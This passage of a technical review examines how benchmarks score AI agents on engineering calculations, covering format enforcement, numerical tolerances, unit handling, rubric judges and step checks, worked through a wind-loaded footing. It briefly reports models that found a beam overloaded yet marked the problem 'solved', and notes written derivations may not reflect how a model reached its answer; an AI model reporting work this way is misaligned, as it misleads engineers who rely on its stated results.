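Z is never greater than 1, so the probability of the right answer cannot fall. In the footing example, the probability of the right first digit rose from 10 to 17 percent, even though the wrong digit gained more.

In tests of eleven open models, enforcing the output format gave scores at least as high as using the same prompt without enforcement. The most consistent gains came from rules that excluded impossible answers. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Requiring plain-text answers of exactly four letters raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.8 to 89.9 percent. A rule that a footing's width must be positive would likewise exclude impossible answers.

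The proof assumes that the reasoning is fixed, so it does not cover a grammar that changes the reasoning. It also counts a correct answer in an unreadable form as wrong. Finally, it applies to only one exact string, but a model may have several ways to write the same correct record, with different spacing or field order, and a grammar may forbid the one it would normally use.

That could help explain Ray's calendar results, although Ray did not test this. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests. When the prompt asked for JSON, every record had the right form and 91.5 percent were correct. With the schema enforced, all still had the right form, but only 48 percent were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations.

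Ray's main test used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (learned numbers), far smaller than the models in most engineering studies. The table compares asking for JSON with enforcing a schema that allowed only the answer.

| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the right form | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answers, whatever the form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers in a usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
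| Records in the right form but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the format barely changed the share of correct answers that a program could use, but it turned almost all the visible format failures into well-formed records with wrong answers. These are worse for an engineering calculation because a parser accepts them, whereas it can reject a malformed record and request another.

#### Room to reason

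Much of the disagreement arises because some tests give the model room to work out the answer before it fills in the record and others do not. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on 100 hard competition mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 percent with ordinary step-by-step answers and 52.5 percent with a long JSON schema that had fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check.

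The main cause was the limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49 percent of the JSON replies. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased the score to 84 percent. Fan reports no parser failures despite the cut-off replies. When Fan's scoring program could not read a reply's JSON, it took the last number in the reply, so it could count unfinished work as a wrong answer, as EngTrace's parser could.

The schema's length also affected scores. Haiku scored about 90 percent with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, so Fan's results are compatible with the small gain Lee and colleagues found for the same model with simpler formats. The score of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent with the long schema, even though none of its replies hit the limit.

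The evidence is less clear for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7 percent with the long schema and 89.3 percent without it. In a later rerun, it scored only 60 and 63 percent with the long schema, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in the company's service, but that is unconfirmed, which leaves some doubt about the claim that the model is unaffected. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on a harder set of 133 problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

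Forcing a model to answer through a tool call can keep it from reasoning first. When Fan required GPT-4o mini to answer this way, it usually wrote only the call's parameters, and its accuracy was 10 percent, compared with 60 percent for free-form answers. When the model could choose whether to use the tool, it usually answered in ordinary text and scored 57 percent. An agent that has to submit a footing width through a tool should therefore be allowed to write out the derivation first.

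Several studies found that reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovers most of the loss. One way is to let the model answer freely, then use a second request to put the answer into the record. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened 2. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) uses a single reply, in which the model writes freely until it produces a chosen token that switches on the grammar for the final answer.

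The evidence from 2026 does not show that strict formats generally lower accuracy. The losses are large for small or older models, long schemas, tight output limits and formats that leave no room for reasoning. Recent models that reason first and then fill in a short JSON record lose little or no accuracy in most tests. However, these studies used mathematics, logic, science and scheduling problems, and Nguyen and colleagues note that their JSON formats were simple. A frame analysis can require hundreds of joints and members in one record, so an engineering team would need to test its own problems with and without a strict format.

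### Mismatched formats between components

Format problems are common in finished software as well as in benchmarks. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, examined 100 open-source applications built on language models, in the versions available in May 2024. In 26, the model's output could be incompatible with the component that used it. In 83, the application did not properly check the format of the input it gave the model. These figures do not measure how often the defects cause failures.

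The finance module of h2oGPT, one of the applications, requires JSON, but the model sometimes returned values in a notation the module could not read. Even when the JSON was readable, a record might lack a field, leave out a dollar sign or give the time in the wrong format. Constrained decoding with a detailed enough schema could prevent these errors, but not the more common errors in handling input. PDF-ChatBot, for example, treated scanned documents as empty files. An engineer who uploaded a scanned soil report to such a program would get an answer that was not based on the report.

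Format mismatches can occur in more places when a system has several agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) collected 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 projects and analysed the 944 that concerned several agents working together. The largest category was problems with coordinating the agents and carrying out their tasks. It includes format mismatches but is much broader, so its size does not show how common format mismatches are.

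In one report about CrewAI, a toolkit for building systems of language-model agents, a manager agent passed on a set of named values where the schema required plain text. The developer who reported this proposed requiring JSON for every message. That would help with syntax and types, but the agents' developers would still have to agree on what each field means, such as whether b is the full width of a footing or half of it.

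## Numerical accuracy

A benchmark needs a rule for deciding whether a number is close enough to the reference answer. Most rules start from the relative error, which is the size of the difference divided by the size of the reference:

relative error = |y_pred − y_ref| / |y_ref|

Here y_pred is the agent's value and y_ref is the reference. If an agent gives a footing width of 3.82 m and the reference is 3.79 m, the relative error is 0.03/3.79, or 0.8 percent.

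The absolute error is the difference, 0.03 m. It works for one kind of quantity at a time, but Zheng and colleagues rejected it for their benchmark because heat and airflow quantities span many orders of magnitude. For example, accepting any answer within 0.05 of the reference would be reasonable for the footing's width in metres. But the same rule would accept a steel plate 0.06 m thick when the reference is 0.012 m, and reject a soil pressure of 200.1 kPa when the reference is 200 kPa.

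Relative error is misleading when the reference value is close to zero and undefined when it is exactly zero. For example, a beam whose largest bending moment is 500 kN·m might have a moment of only 0.1 kN·m at some point. An answer of 0.3 kN·m there is 200 percent off, although the difference has no practical effect. A scoring rule therefore also needs a small absolute tolerance.

### Bands and match rules

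Zheng and colleagues sort answers into four bands and give partial credit:

| Relative error | Band | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Exact | 1.0 |
| 1% to under 10% | Acceptable | 0.7 |
| 10% to under 50% | Order-correct | 0.3 |
| 50% or more | Wrong | 0 |

EngTrace, the benchmark built from engineering templates, has a match rule instead. Each value either matches or doesn't, and Gull and colleagues give half credit only when a problem asks for several values and some of them match. A value ŷ matches the reference y if

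|c·ŷ − y| ≤ max(0.002·|y|, min(c·u(ŷ), 0.01·|y|), u(y))

In this formula, u is one unit in the last digit shown, so u(3.79) is 0.01. The factor c converts units and equals 1 when the reply and the reference use the same unit. The difference must be no larger than the largest of these allowances:

- 0.2 percent of the reference
- one unit in the reply's last digit, up to 1 percent of the reference
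- one unit in the reference's last digit

An answer of 3.82 m gets different scores under the two rules. Its relative error of 0.8 percent puts it in the "exact" band, with a score of 1.0. Under the match rule, the allowances are 0.0076, 0.01 and 0.01 m, and the difference of 0.03 m exceeds all three, so the answer scores 0.

A reply of "3.8 m" would pass both. It shows one decimal, so one unit in its last digit is 0.1 m, but the rule caps the allowance at 1 percent of the reference, or 0.038 m. The reply differs from the reference by 0.01 m, which is within that limit. The digit allowances keep a correctly rounded answer from failing because it has few digits. The last one also provides the absolute allowance that a reference near zero needs, but it has no cap. If the reference is 0.05, the rule accepts 0.06, which is 20 percent too high.

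Such loose matches were rare. Of the 22,635 numerical answers that the EngTrace program accepted, 93.1 percent were within 0.2 percent of the reference and only 0.4 percent were more than 1 percent away. The rule is much stricter for the seventeen templates that specify how to round the answer, where the digits must match exactly. Of the 126 answers from the top five models that the program marked wrong, 38 were within 0.2 percent of the reference but did not have the required digits.

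The choice of scoring rule matters more when more answers are nearly right. In Zheng and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 was within 1 percent of the correct answer on 51.9 percent of the problems and between 1 and 10 percent off on another 29.0 percent. Its accuracy is therefore 52 percent with a 1 percent tolerance and 81 percent with a 10 percent tolerance, while the bands give an average score of about 75 percent. In EngTrace, the models' answers were mostly either very close or clearly wrong. When Gull and colleagues halved and doubled the 0.2 percent tolerance, no two models with a statistically significant difference swapped ranks.

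### Units and signs

The footing reply "3790", right in millimetres but not in metres, shows why units are difficult to score.

Zheng and colleagues score the number and the unit separately. Their software recognises equivalent units, such as Pa and N/m², and a wrong unit does not affect the numerical score. A reply of "3.79 mm" would therefore get full marks for its number, although it describes a footing less than 4 mm wide. The mistake would appear only in the unit score.

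The figure for correct units is separate from numerical accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the right unit on 52.6 percent of the problems but came within 10 percent of the right number on only 23.6 percent. The published totals do not show how often a right number had a wrong unit.

EngTrace ignores the written unit. Its program multiplies the value by each of a fixed set of factors (a thousand, a million, a billion, a trillion, 100, 60, 3,600 and the inverse of each) and accepts it if any result matches the reference. This avoids penalizing an engineer's ordinary choice of unit. In one round of 15 hand calculations, even the experts who certified the templates gave two answers in pascals when the reference was in kilopascals.

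The table shows both rules applied to the footing, on the assumption that the band score compares the numbers as written, without converting them to metres.

| Reply | Is it right? | Band score for the number | Match rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3790 mm | Yes | 0 | Accepted |
| 3.79 mm | No, 1,000 times too small | 1.0 | Accepted |
| 3790 m | No, 1,000 times too large | 0 | Accepted |
| 227.4 m | No, 60 times too large | 0 | Accepted |
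| 12.43 ft | Yes | 0 | Rejected |

The match rule accepts 227.4 m because its set of conversion factors includes 60, for minutes to seconds, and the program does not check whether the quantity is a time. It rejects the correct answer in feet because 0.3048 is not in the set. The factor of a thousand is the most worrying for engineering, because it is easy to mix up N and kN, or mm and m.

EngTrace also ignores signs, because one engineer may write a downward deflection as negative and another as positive. It therefore accepts −500 kN for 500 kN even when the sign distinguishes tension from compression. The bands instead treat a reversed sign as a 200 percent error and give 0, even when only the convention differs.

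The EngTrace program can also miss swapped values, because it searches for each reference value anywhere in the final answer. In the footing problem, a rectangular footing 3 m wide and 4.46 m long carries the loads if its long side runs in the direction the wind tips it. An agent that swapped the two dimensions would state the same two numbers and pass, but its footing would put about 239 kPa on soil that can take 200 kPa.

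These gaps had little effect on the published EngTrace scores. When Gull and colleagues rescored the replies with a stricter rule, no model's score changed by more than 0.008. Among other changes, the stricter rule accepted a unit factor only where the written unit allowed it and ignored the sign only where it was a matter of convention. The eleven models rarely made unit or sign errors on examination-style problems, but the looser rule could miss these errors in an agent that makes them more often.

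### The undersized footing

A design with a small relative error can still be unsafe. The reply that ignored the wind gave a width of 2.83 m, which is 25 percent below the correct 3.79 m. It falls in the "order-correct" band and scores 0.3.

The pressure under that footing requires a different formula from the one used for the correct width. The wind moves the load 0.5 m from the centre, a distance called the eccentricity e. This is more than a sixth of the footing's 2.83 m width, so one edge lifts and the pressure under the rest forms a triangle, rising from zero where contact ends to a maximum q at the loaded edge. *Footing Soil Pressure from Biaxial Loading* (Moffitt, 2019) gives the two conditions that determine this triangle. The total pressure must equal the vertical load V, and V times e must equal the overturning moment, which means that the centre of the pressure lies directly under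 the load.

1. The distance from the load to the loaded edge is B/2 − e = 1.415 − 0.5 = 0.915 m.
2. The centre of a triangle is a third of the way from its tall side, so the footing touches the soil over a length of 3 × 0.915 = 2.745 m. The remaining 8.5 cm lifts off.
3. The total pressure is half of q times that length times the width B, and it must equal V. This gives

q = 2V / [3B(B/2 − e)] = 3,200 / (3 × 2.83 × 0.915) ≈ 412 kPa

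The soil's allowable bearing pressure is 200 kPa. A footing that is 25 percent too narrow puts more than twice that pressure on the soil, because it has less area and resists tipping less.

The same calculation for other widths shows how poorly the score tracks the pressure.

| Width | Relative error | Band score | Highest soil pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.76 m | 0.8% | 1.0 | 203 kPa |
| 3.42 m | 9.8% | 0.7 | 257 kPa |
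| 4.00 m | 5.5% | 0.7 | 175 kPa |
| 2.83 m | 25.3% | 0.3 | 412 kPa |
| 4.75 m | 25.3% | 0.3 | 116 kPa |
| 1.90 m | 49.9% | 0.3 | 1,248 kPa |

The excess pressure at 3.76 m hardly matters. Moffitt repeats an earlier author's warning that the assumptions behind such calculations are too uncertain to justify great refinement. At 3.42 m the pressure exceeds the limit by 28 percent, which does matter, yet the answer still counts as "acceptable". At 1.90 m the pressure is more than six times the limit, and the answer receives the same credit as the safe but wasteful 4.75 m. The match rule also fails to separate safe errors from unsafe ones, because it gives 0 to every width in the table, including 4.00 m and 3.76 m.

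### Conservative and unconservative errors

Engineers call an error conservative if it makes the design safer than necessary, and unconservative if it makes the design less safe. The 4.75 m footing is conservative. It covers 57 percent more ground than the correct one, which wastes concrete, but the soil can carry it. The 2.83 m footing is unconservative.

Absolute relative error does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and neither does a tolerance that extends equally far above and below the reference. An estimate of the heat reaching an aircraft's skin scores 0.7 in the bands whether it is 8 percent too low or 8 percent too high, although only the low estimate leads to a heat shield that is too thin.

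Keeping the sign of the error helps, but whether a positive or negative error is safe depends on the quantity. Overestimating the width of a footing is conservative, but overestimating the strength of the soil is not. The safe direction can also differ between two checks on the same design. A wider footing lowers the soil pressure, but it extends further from the column, which can increase the bending in the concrete.

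According to Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, if a design fails when a quantity such as stress is too large, the conservative estimate is the highest plausible one. It is the lowest plausible one if the design fails when the quantity is too small, such as the load at which a column buckles. Different checks may need different assumptions, so no single set of inputs is conservative for all of them.

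In Wilke's test, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the dimensions of a steel shelf bracket from one photograph and analysed its strength. Wilke then measured the bracket and reported most of the larger errors with their signs. The agents estimated the arm length as 125 mm when it was 150 mm, and the thickness as 2.5 mm when it was 3.0 mm. Both estimates are 17 percent too low, but the error in arm length makes the calculated stress too low, which is unconservative, while the error in thickness makes it too high, which is conservative.

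For a simple bracket arm with a given load at its end, stress is proportional to L/t² and deflection to L³/t³, where L is the length and t the thickness. The agent's estimates of L and t are each 5/6 of the true value, so the calculated stress is 20 percent too high, which is conservative, and the errors in the deflection cancel. An average of the input errors would not show either effect. This calculation ignores the holes, which the agent also made too small, and the other details of the real bracket.

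### What averages hide

A common summary of numerical accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, the average of the relative errors over all n problems:

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |y_pred − y_ref| / |y_ref|

An agent that sizes every footing 3 percent too wide has the same mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), 3 percent, as one that sizes every footing 3 percent too narrow.

One large error can also dominate the mean. Suppose an agent sizes ten footings, is off by exactly 1 percent on nine of them, and gives the tenth in millimetres, as 3790, when the program expects 3.79 metres. The tenth error is 99,900 percent, so the MAPE is (9 × 1 + 99,900)/10, or about 9,991 percent. The other nine footings contribute only 0.9 percentage points to that figure.

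The median error, the middle value when the errors are in order, is 1 percent. It describes the typical footing well, but it would stay at 1 percent however large the error in the tenth footing was. If the tenth width were 2.83 m instead of 3.79 m, the MAPE would be 3.4 percent and the median still 1 percent, and a reader could not tell from either figure that one footing in ten overloads the soil by a factor of two.

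The mean also treats underestimates and overestimates unequally, for reasons unrelated to safety. A positive quantity can be at most 100 percent too low but any amount too high. A footing with almost no width has an error of nearly 100 percent, while one with three times the correct width has an error of 200 percent. Choosing between agents by their MAPE can therefore favour the one that makes footings too small.

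It is more useful to report how many errors were unconservative and how large the worst one was than to average the signed errors, because positive and negative errors cancel. For example, one footing of 2.83 m and one of 4.75 m have an average signed error of zero.

### Measuring the distance from a limit

Some engineering evaluations do measure how far a design is from a limit. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, had agents design buildings and checked the designs against wind and earthquake rules. For a quantity that must stay below a limit, they calculate

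margin = (limit − value) / |limit|

The sign is reversed for a quantity that must stay above its limit, so a negative margin always means a violation. The smallest margin over all the checks determines whether the design passes. For soil pressure, the 2.83 m footing has a margin of (200 − 412)/200 = −1.06, and the 4.75 m footing has +0.42. The margin therefore clearly distinguishes two footings that have the same relative error.

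A margin still depends on the calculation method. Caltrans' uniform-pressure method gives a width of 3.37 m for this footing, with a margin of zero. For the same width, the straight-line formula gives a pressure of 266 kPa and a margin of −0.33. A benchmark that reports margins has to specify the method, as it does for the reference answer.

Jiang and colleagues record the margins for each design, but their main results are the shares of designs that pass, so a building that misses a limit by 1 percent counts the same as one that misses it by 100 percent. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) also summarize their results as a pass rate, called a compliance rate, in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, although their program lists the actual value, the limit and the excess for each violation. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) sorts failed designs by type of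 error. One type is breaking a stated limit, but the label does not show by how much.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave models problems about steel beams with loads set at known percentages above or below the load at which the beam collapses. Above the collapse load, one of the requested quantities has no valid value, so the correct response is to decline. They separately asked each model to calculate the collapse load.

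Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that load with median errors of at most 0.014 percent. Yet they rejected only 1, 0 and 2 of 20 overloaded beams, respectively, and some of the beams they accepted were loaded to 10 to 30 percent above their collapse load. In one case, the load was 2.211 times the reference load and the limit was about 1.701 times the reference load. Opus 5 stated that the load exceeded the limit but still marked the problem "solved".

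The wording of the problems accounts for some of these results. The problems did not specify which of two beam sections governs the strength at the middle support. If the stronger one does, only six of the 20 beams are overloaded, but the three models rejected at most one of those six. Newer models did much better in the same October 2026 test, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 20 overloaded beams without rejecting any sound ones.

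## Methodological validity

The validity of a calculation's method doesn't depend on the number it produces. For the footing, a valid method has to include the column's load and the moment from the wind, and use a pressure formula that applies at the resulting eccentricity. It also needs a defensible assumption about whether the allowable 200 kPa already includes the safety factor.

A valid method can still give a wrong number. Suppose an agent correctly derives B³ = 8B + 24 for the width B of a footing, but makes a mistake solving it and reports 3.49 m. The design is unsafe because the footing would put about 244 kPa on the soil, 22 percent more than the soil can take. The mistake is easy to find, because substituting 3.49 into the equation gives 42.5 on the left and 51.9 on the right. Once someone corrects it, the same derivation works for other loads.

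An invalid method can also give the right number. The footing reply added a flat 80 percent to the area "for the moment" and still arrived at 3.79 m. An engineer who reuses that formula on another column will probably get the wrong width.

### A formula in which the moment cancels out

Youwai and colleagues gave their foundation-design agents written instructions with the formulas for each type of problem. The example they print for shallow foundations has this formula for the area of the footing:

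A = (V ± M/e) / q_allow

V is the vertical load, M is the moment, q_allow is the allowable soil pressure, and e is the eccentricity, which the instructions define as M/V. Dividing M by M/V gives V, so the moment cancels out:

A = (V ± V) / q_allow

The minus sign gives an area of zero. The plus sign gives 2V/q_allow, which doesn't depend on the moment. For the footing problem, that is 3,200/200 = 16 m², or a square 4.0 m wide. The correct width is 3.79 m, so the footing is safe and only 5.5 percent too wide.

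The table shows the effect of changing only the wind. The required widths come from the straight-line pressure formula, except in the last row, which uses the version for a partly lifted footing.

| Moment | Width from the formula | Width required | Highest pressure under a 4.0 m footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kN·m | 4.0 m | 3.00 m | 109 kPa |
| 800 kN·m | 4.0 m | 3.79 m | 175 kPa |
| 1,067 kN·m | 4.0 m | 4.00 m | 200 kPa |
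| 3,000 kN·m | 4.0 m | 5.64 m | 2,133 kPa |

At 3,000 kN·m, the eccentricity is 3,000/1,600 = 1.875 m, so the load acts only 12.5 cm from the edge of the 4.0 m footing. The soil there would carry more than ten times the allowable pressure. Caltrans' uniform-pressure method gives a required width of 5.27 m instead of 5.64 m, but the formula's answer is far too small by either method.

The formula is safe at lower moments because doubling the area halves the average pressure, to 100 kPa. As long as the whole base stays in contact with the soil, the highest pressure is at most twice the average, so it cannot exceed 200 kPa. A 4.0 m footing stays in full contact up to a moment of about 1,067 kN·m. The formula's apparent logic does not explain why it is safe in this range.

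The next line of the instructions requires an effective area, the basis of Caltrans' method, for larger moments, where the eccentricity exceeds B/6. An agent that followed both lines would waste concrete at small moments and switch to a sound method at 3,000 kN·m. The formula is dangerous if an agent or an engineer uses it without the line below it.

The formula may also be a misprint that a capable model ignores. With Grok 3, a 2025 model, the system with these instructions got full marks for accuracy and reasoning on the dimensions of shallow foundations, but the marks do not show which formula the agent used.

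Changing the inputs is a simple way to expose a formula like this. It would pass a benchmark that used only the 800 kN·m footing and allowed a 10 percent error, but it would fail a second version with a larger moment. EngTrace has 15 versions of each problem template, and Gull and colleagues found that the share of templates on which a model solved all 15 ranged from 31 percent for gpt-oss-20b to 90 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model can also fail some versions because of a slip rather than a bad formula, so finding the cause requires checking the steps.

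### Rating the written solution

Zheng and colleagues rate each solution in TPS-CalcBench, their test of heat and airflow calculations, with a rubric based on what a senior engineer would check in a junior colleague's work.

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Right formulas for the conditions | 20% |
| Given values read and used correctly | 15% |
| Consistent units | 15% |
| Correct arithmetic and algebra | 15% |
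| Physically plausible values | 10% |
| Result interpreted in context | 10% |
| Clear presentation | 10% |
| Assumptions stated and justified | 5% |

Each quality gets 0, 1 or 2 points. With s for the points and w for the weight, the total out of 100 is

S = 100 × Σ w × s/2

The total score is only a rough measure of a solution's method. A solution with the wrong formula and full marks for everything else scores 80. One with the right formula, half marks for units, and nothing for assumptions, interpretation or presentation scores 67.5. Zheng and colleagues treat 70 as the threshold for good reasoning, so only the solution with the wrong formula would pass. A wrong formula will often lose points for plausibility too, but the rubric does not guarantee it.

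The low weight for assumptions is also questionable. In the footing problem, assuming that the 200 kPa does not include the safety factor changes the width from 3.79 to 5.55 m, yet an answer that didn't state this assumption would lose at most 5 points.

#### How far to trust the judge

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a language model, rates each solution using the problem, the reference solution and examples of each score. To test these ratings, Zheng and colleagues had a domain expert independently rate 62 solutions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means two raters agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they agree completely. Kappa was 0.78 for the choice of formula, 0.68 for physical plausibility and 0.75 overall.

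The judge scored formulas 0.04 points out of 2 lower than the expert did, but it scored plausibility 0.11 points higher, interpretation 0.09 higher and arithmetic 0.08 higher. Zheng and colleagues link the higher scores to a known tendency of such judges to reward well-organized text whether or not it is correct, though the comparison did not test that explanation. For arithmetic, a program that redoes the calculation is a better check than a judge whose scores may depend on layout.

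The leniency hardly affected the order of the six models in the sample. The judge's ranking and the expert's had a correlation of 0.94, which for six models without ties means that two adjacent models swapped places. With only one expert, the test cannot measure how much two engineers would have disagreed.

#### Right answers with weak reasoning

Zheng and colleagues sorted the solutions by whether the answer was within 10 percent of the reference and whether the rubric score was at least 70. The table shows three of the six models they report, which date from 2025 and early 2026.

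| Result | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good reasoning | 68.4% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Right answer, weak reasoning | 12.6% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Wrong answer, good reasoning | 6.3% | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| Wrong answer, weak reasoning | 12.7% | 26.2% | 69.1% |

Right answers with weak reasoning seem to make up a similar share of all answers for each of the three models, but the models gave very different numbers of right answers. Weak reasoning accounts for about 16 percent of GPT-5.2's right answers and 40 percent of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's, so a right answer from Gemini, the weaker model, is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

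Zheng and colleagues describe correct answers whose solutions scored below 70 as reached by physically unjustified reasoning. The threshold does not establish this, because a solution can score below 70 for poor explanation, and one with a wrong formula can score above 70. The true share of right answers from wrong methods could therefore be higher or lower than the share below the threshold.

One example asks for a proof that, at very high speeds, a vehicle's pressure and lift coefficients stop depending on its Mach number (its speed divided by the speed of sound). GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 both reached the correct conclusion, so a program that compared only the conclusions would have marked both correct. But GPT-5.2 used an approximation that is valid only up to about Mach 3, and the judge gave it 0 for its choice of formula and 20 out of 100 overall. GLM-5 used the theory for hypersonic flow and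 scored 100.

On a problem about mass injected through a vehicle's porous wall, GLM-5 derived a law for groundwater flow and scored 0. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the words "porous" and "injection" led it to the wrong field.

Choosing the wrong formula was the most common error, at about 18 percent of all the errors the judge tagged. Invented formulas, constants and physical laws made up about another 14 percent. Both figures are missing a lot of data because the judge often reached its own length limit, which left 160 of the 400 GPT-5.2 solutions it rated with an overall score but no error tags. The 18 percent also covers both solutions with right answers and solutions with wrong ones, so it does not measure how often a close answer came from a wrong formula.

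The models' knowledge of formulas varied greatly by subject. GPT-5.2 averaged 93 on Newtonian theory, a simple and widely published way to estimate surface pressure, and 12 on viscous interaction, the effect of slowed air near a surface on the pressure around it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models see few examples of the specialist formulas in training. An agent's record on common formulas may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will use a valid method on an unusual problem.

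### Comparing the steps with a known derivation

Gull and colleagues compare each reply with the milestones in EngTrace's reference solution, which are intermediate quantities that the question does not give. A reply gets credit for a milestone if it states the value to within 0.5 percent, with some allowance for units.

When the program cannot find a milestone quantity in a reply, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a language model from outside the tested families, classifies it as reached in another form, not needed, or missed. Only milestones that the reply reached count towards the score, called milestone coverage. MiMo-V2.5-Pro classified between 11 and 24 percent of the milestones, depending on the model that wrote the reply.

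Average coverage across the eleven models, most of them from 2026, ranged from 81 percent (gpt-oss-20b) to 92 percent (Claude Sonnet 5). Coverage also measures how much of a failed solution is worth keeping. For the four lowest-scoring models, replies with wrong answers contained 46 to 59 percent of the milestones. When the same replies were matched against a different version of the problem, they contained at most 17.5 percent of its milestones, so chance agreement explains only part of the original overlap.

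#### Valid routes that lose credit

Suppose the reference solution for the footing has three milestones: the total load of 1,600 kN, the eccentricity of 0.5 m and the width of 3.79 m. The reply with the flat 80 percent allowance gives the load and the width but not the eccentricity, so its coverage is two out of three.

Another agent might never calculate the eccentricity. It could add the pressure from the load, V/B², to the pressure from the moment, 6M/B³, and set the sum to 200 kPa:

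1,600/B² + 4,800/B³ = 200

This equation is equivalent to B³ = 8B + 24. The agent can check that the base stays in contact by subtracting the two pressures instead of adding them, which gives about 23 kPa at the lightly loaded edge. The method is valid, but its coverage is two out of three, the same as for the solution with the invented allowance, so coverage alone cannot distinguish the two.

Gull and colleagues give a similar case from fluid mechanics. The task was to find the vorticity of a flow, a measure of how fast the fluid spins at a point, and the reference solution calculated two rates of change first. One model combined them algebraically and got the right answer in a single step, so it received credit for only one of three milestones.

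Most of the milestones that the strongest models missed were ones the judge considered unnecessary. When Gull and colleagues excluded milestones judged unnecessary, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's coverage rose from 90 to 98 percent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 92 to 98 percent. The adjusted figure is the fairer measure of a method, although it depends more on the judge.

#### Slips inside correct answers

Another program redoes every calculation it can read in the reply and flags any result that is not correctly rounded. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the correct value is 0.95263.

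The program flagged at least one calculation in 0.6 percent of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers and in 23.2 percent of those from Qwen3-235B-2507, a 2025 model without a separate reasoning stage. Part of the difference comes from how much arithmetic each model writes out. The program could read about 3 calculations per reply from DeepSeek and 10 from Qwen3. Dividing each model's rate by its number of readable calculations per reply reduces the gap from nearly fortyfold to roughly twelvefold.

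Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored almost the same on final answers, but the program flagged 14.3 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers, more than twenty times DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate. That difference matters more than the difference in their scores to an engineer who has to sign off on the written calculation.

The flags are usually right. A domain expert reviewed 189 of them and confirmed 171, or 90 percent, but only 12 of 19 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The absence of flags is much weaker evidence that a reply is correct, because the checks miss most errors. In a separate study, three experts labelled every step in 300 replies from five other models. The arithmetic program and a judge that read the remaining steps together found only 36 percent of the flawed steps that the experts marked inside correct answers. Gull and colleagues calculated that figure using flags from an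 earlier scoring of the study. The final version of the arithmetic program found 43 percent by itself.

Of the 178 flawed steps that the experts marked inside correct answers, 175 were minor calculation slips. This suggests that right answers from wrong methods are rare on EngTrace, whereas Zheng and colleagues report weak reasoning behind a substantial share of right answers. Some of the difference arises because their threshold penalizes poor explanations and accepts answers up to 10 percent off. The problems also differ. EngTrace uses examination-style problems and sometimes prints the formula in the question, while TPS-CalcBench often requires a model to recognize which of several specialist theories applies.

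#### Wrong rules with right numbers

Few of the replies' correct answers had conceptual errors behind them, so Gull and colleagues planted such errors in 60 sound solutions. They changed the wording of a rule in each solution without changing any number. For example, the hydraulic radius of a channel is the area of the flow divided by the length of wall and bed that the flow touches. The altered step described this as the length divided by the area, but still divided the right numbers, 6.48 by 7.5, and got 0.864 m.

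The programs that check answers, milestones and arithmetic detected none of the 60 altered steps. Four language models also checked these steps, one at a time. Grok 4.6 labelled 22 of the 60 as errors, GPT-5 labelled 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 8. MiMo-V2.5-Pro labelled 16 of the 51 for which it returned a reply. None of the models labelled an unaltered step as an error. They detected far more of 60 planted arithmetic errors, between 43 and 52 each.

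The planted errors are a hard test, but they are unusual in that each altered step misstated the rule and still calculated with the correct one. A reader could therefore reasonably treat the misstatement as a wording mistake. A model that made such an error itself would normally calculate with the wrong rule and get a different number, which the milestone check could catch. The result is most worrying for an engineer who copies the stated rule into a spreadsheet and applies it to new values.

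Another limit of every method that relies on the written solution is that the solution is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Some services return a model's reasoning separately from its reply or not at all, and Gull and colleagues check only the reply. If a written step contains a wrong result but the answer is right, the model may have found the answer in its earlier reasoning and written the steps afterwards. A derivation without errors could likewise have been written to support an answer that the model reached in another way. The derivation is still useful, because an engineer can check whether it supports the answer.

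### Auditing what an agent did

An agent that uses tools leaves better evidence of what it did, because its log can record every tool call, with the inputs and the value returned. If an agent sized a footing by calling a tool with a load of 1,600 kN and a moment of zero, an auditor could see from the log that the wind load was missing, even if the agent's report mentioned it.

Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues used this approach in a manufacturing study, *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (November 2026). Their agents answered questions about ultrasonic metal welding, which joins metal parts by pressing them together and vibrating them. The agents could load the data from a weld and use existing software to classify the welding tool as new, worn or damaged. To answer a typical question, an agent had to find the first weld in a list of eight for which the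 software did not classify the tool as new.

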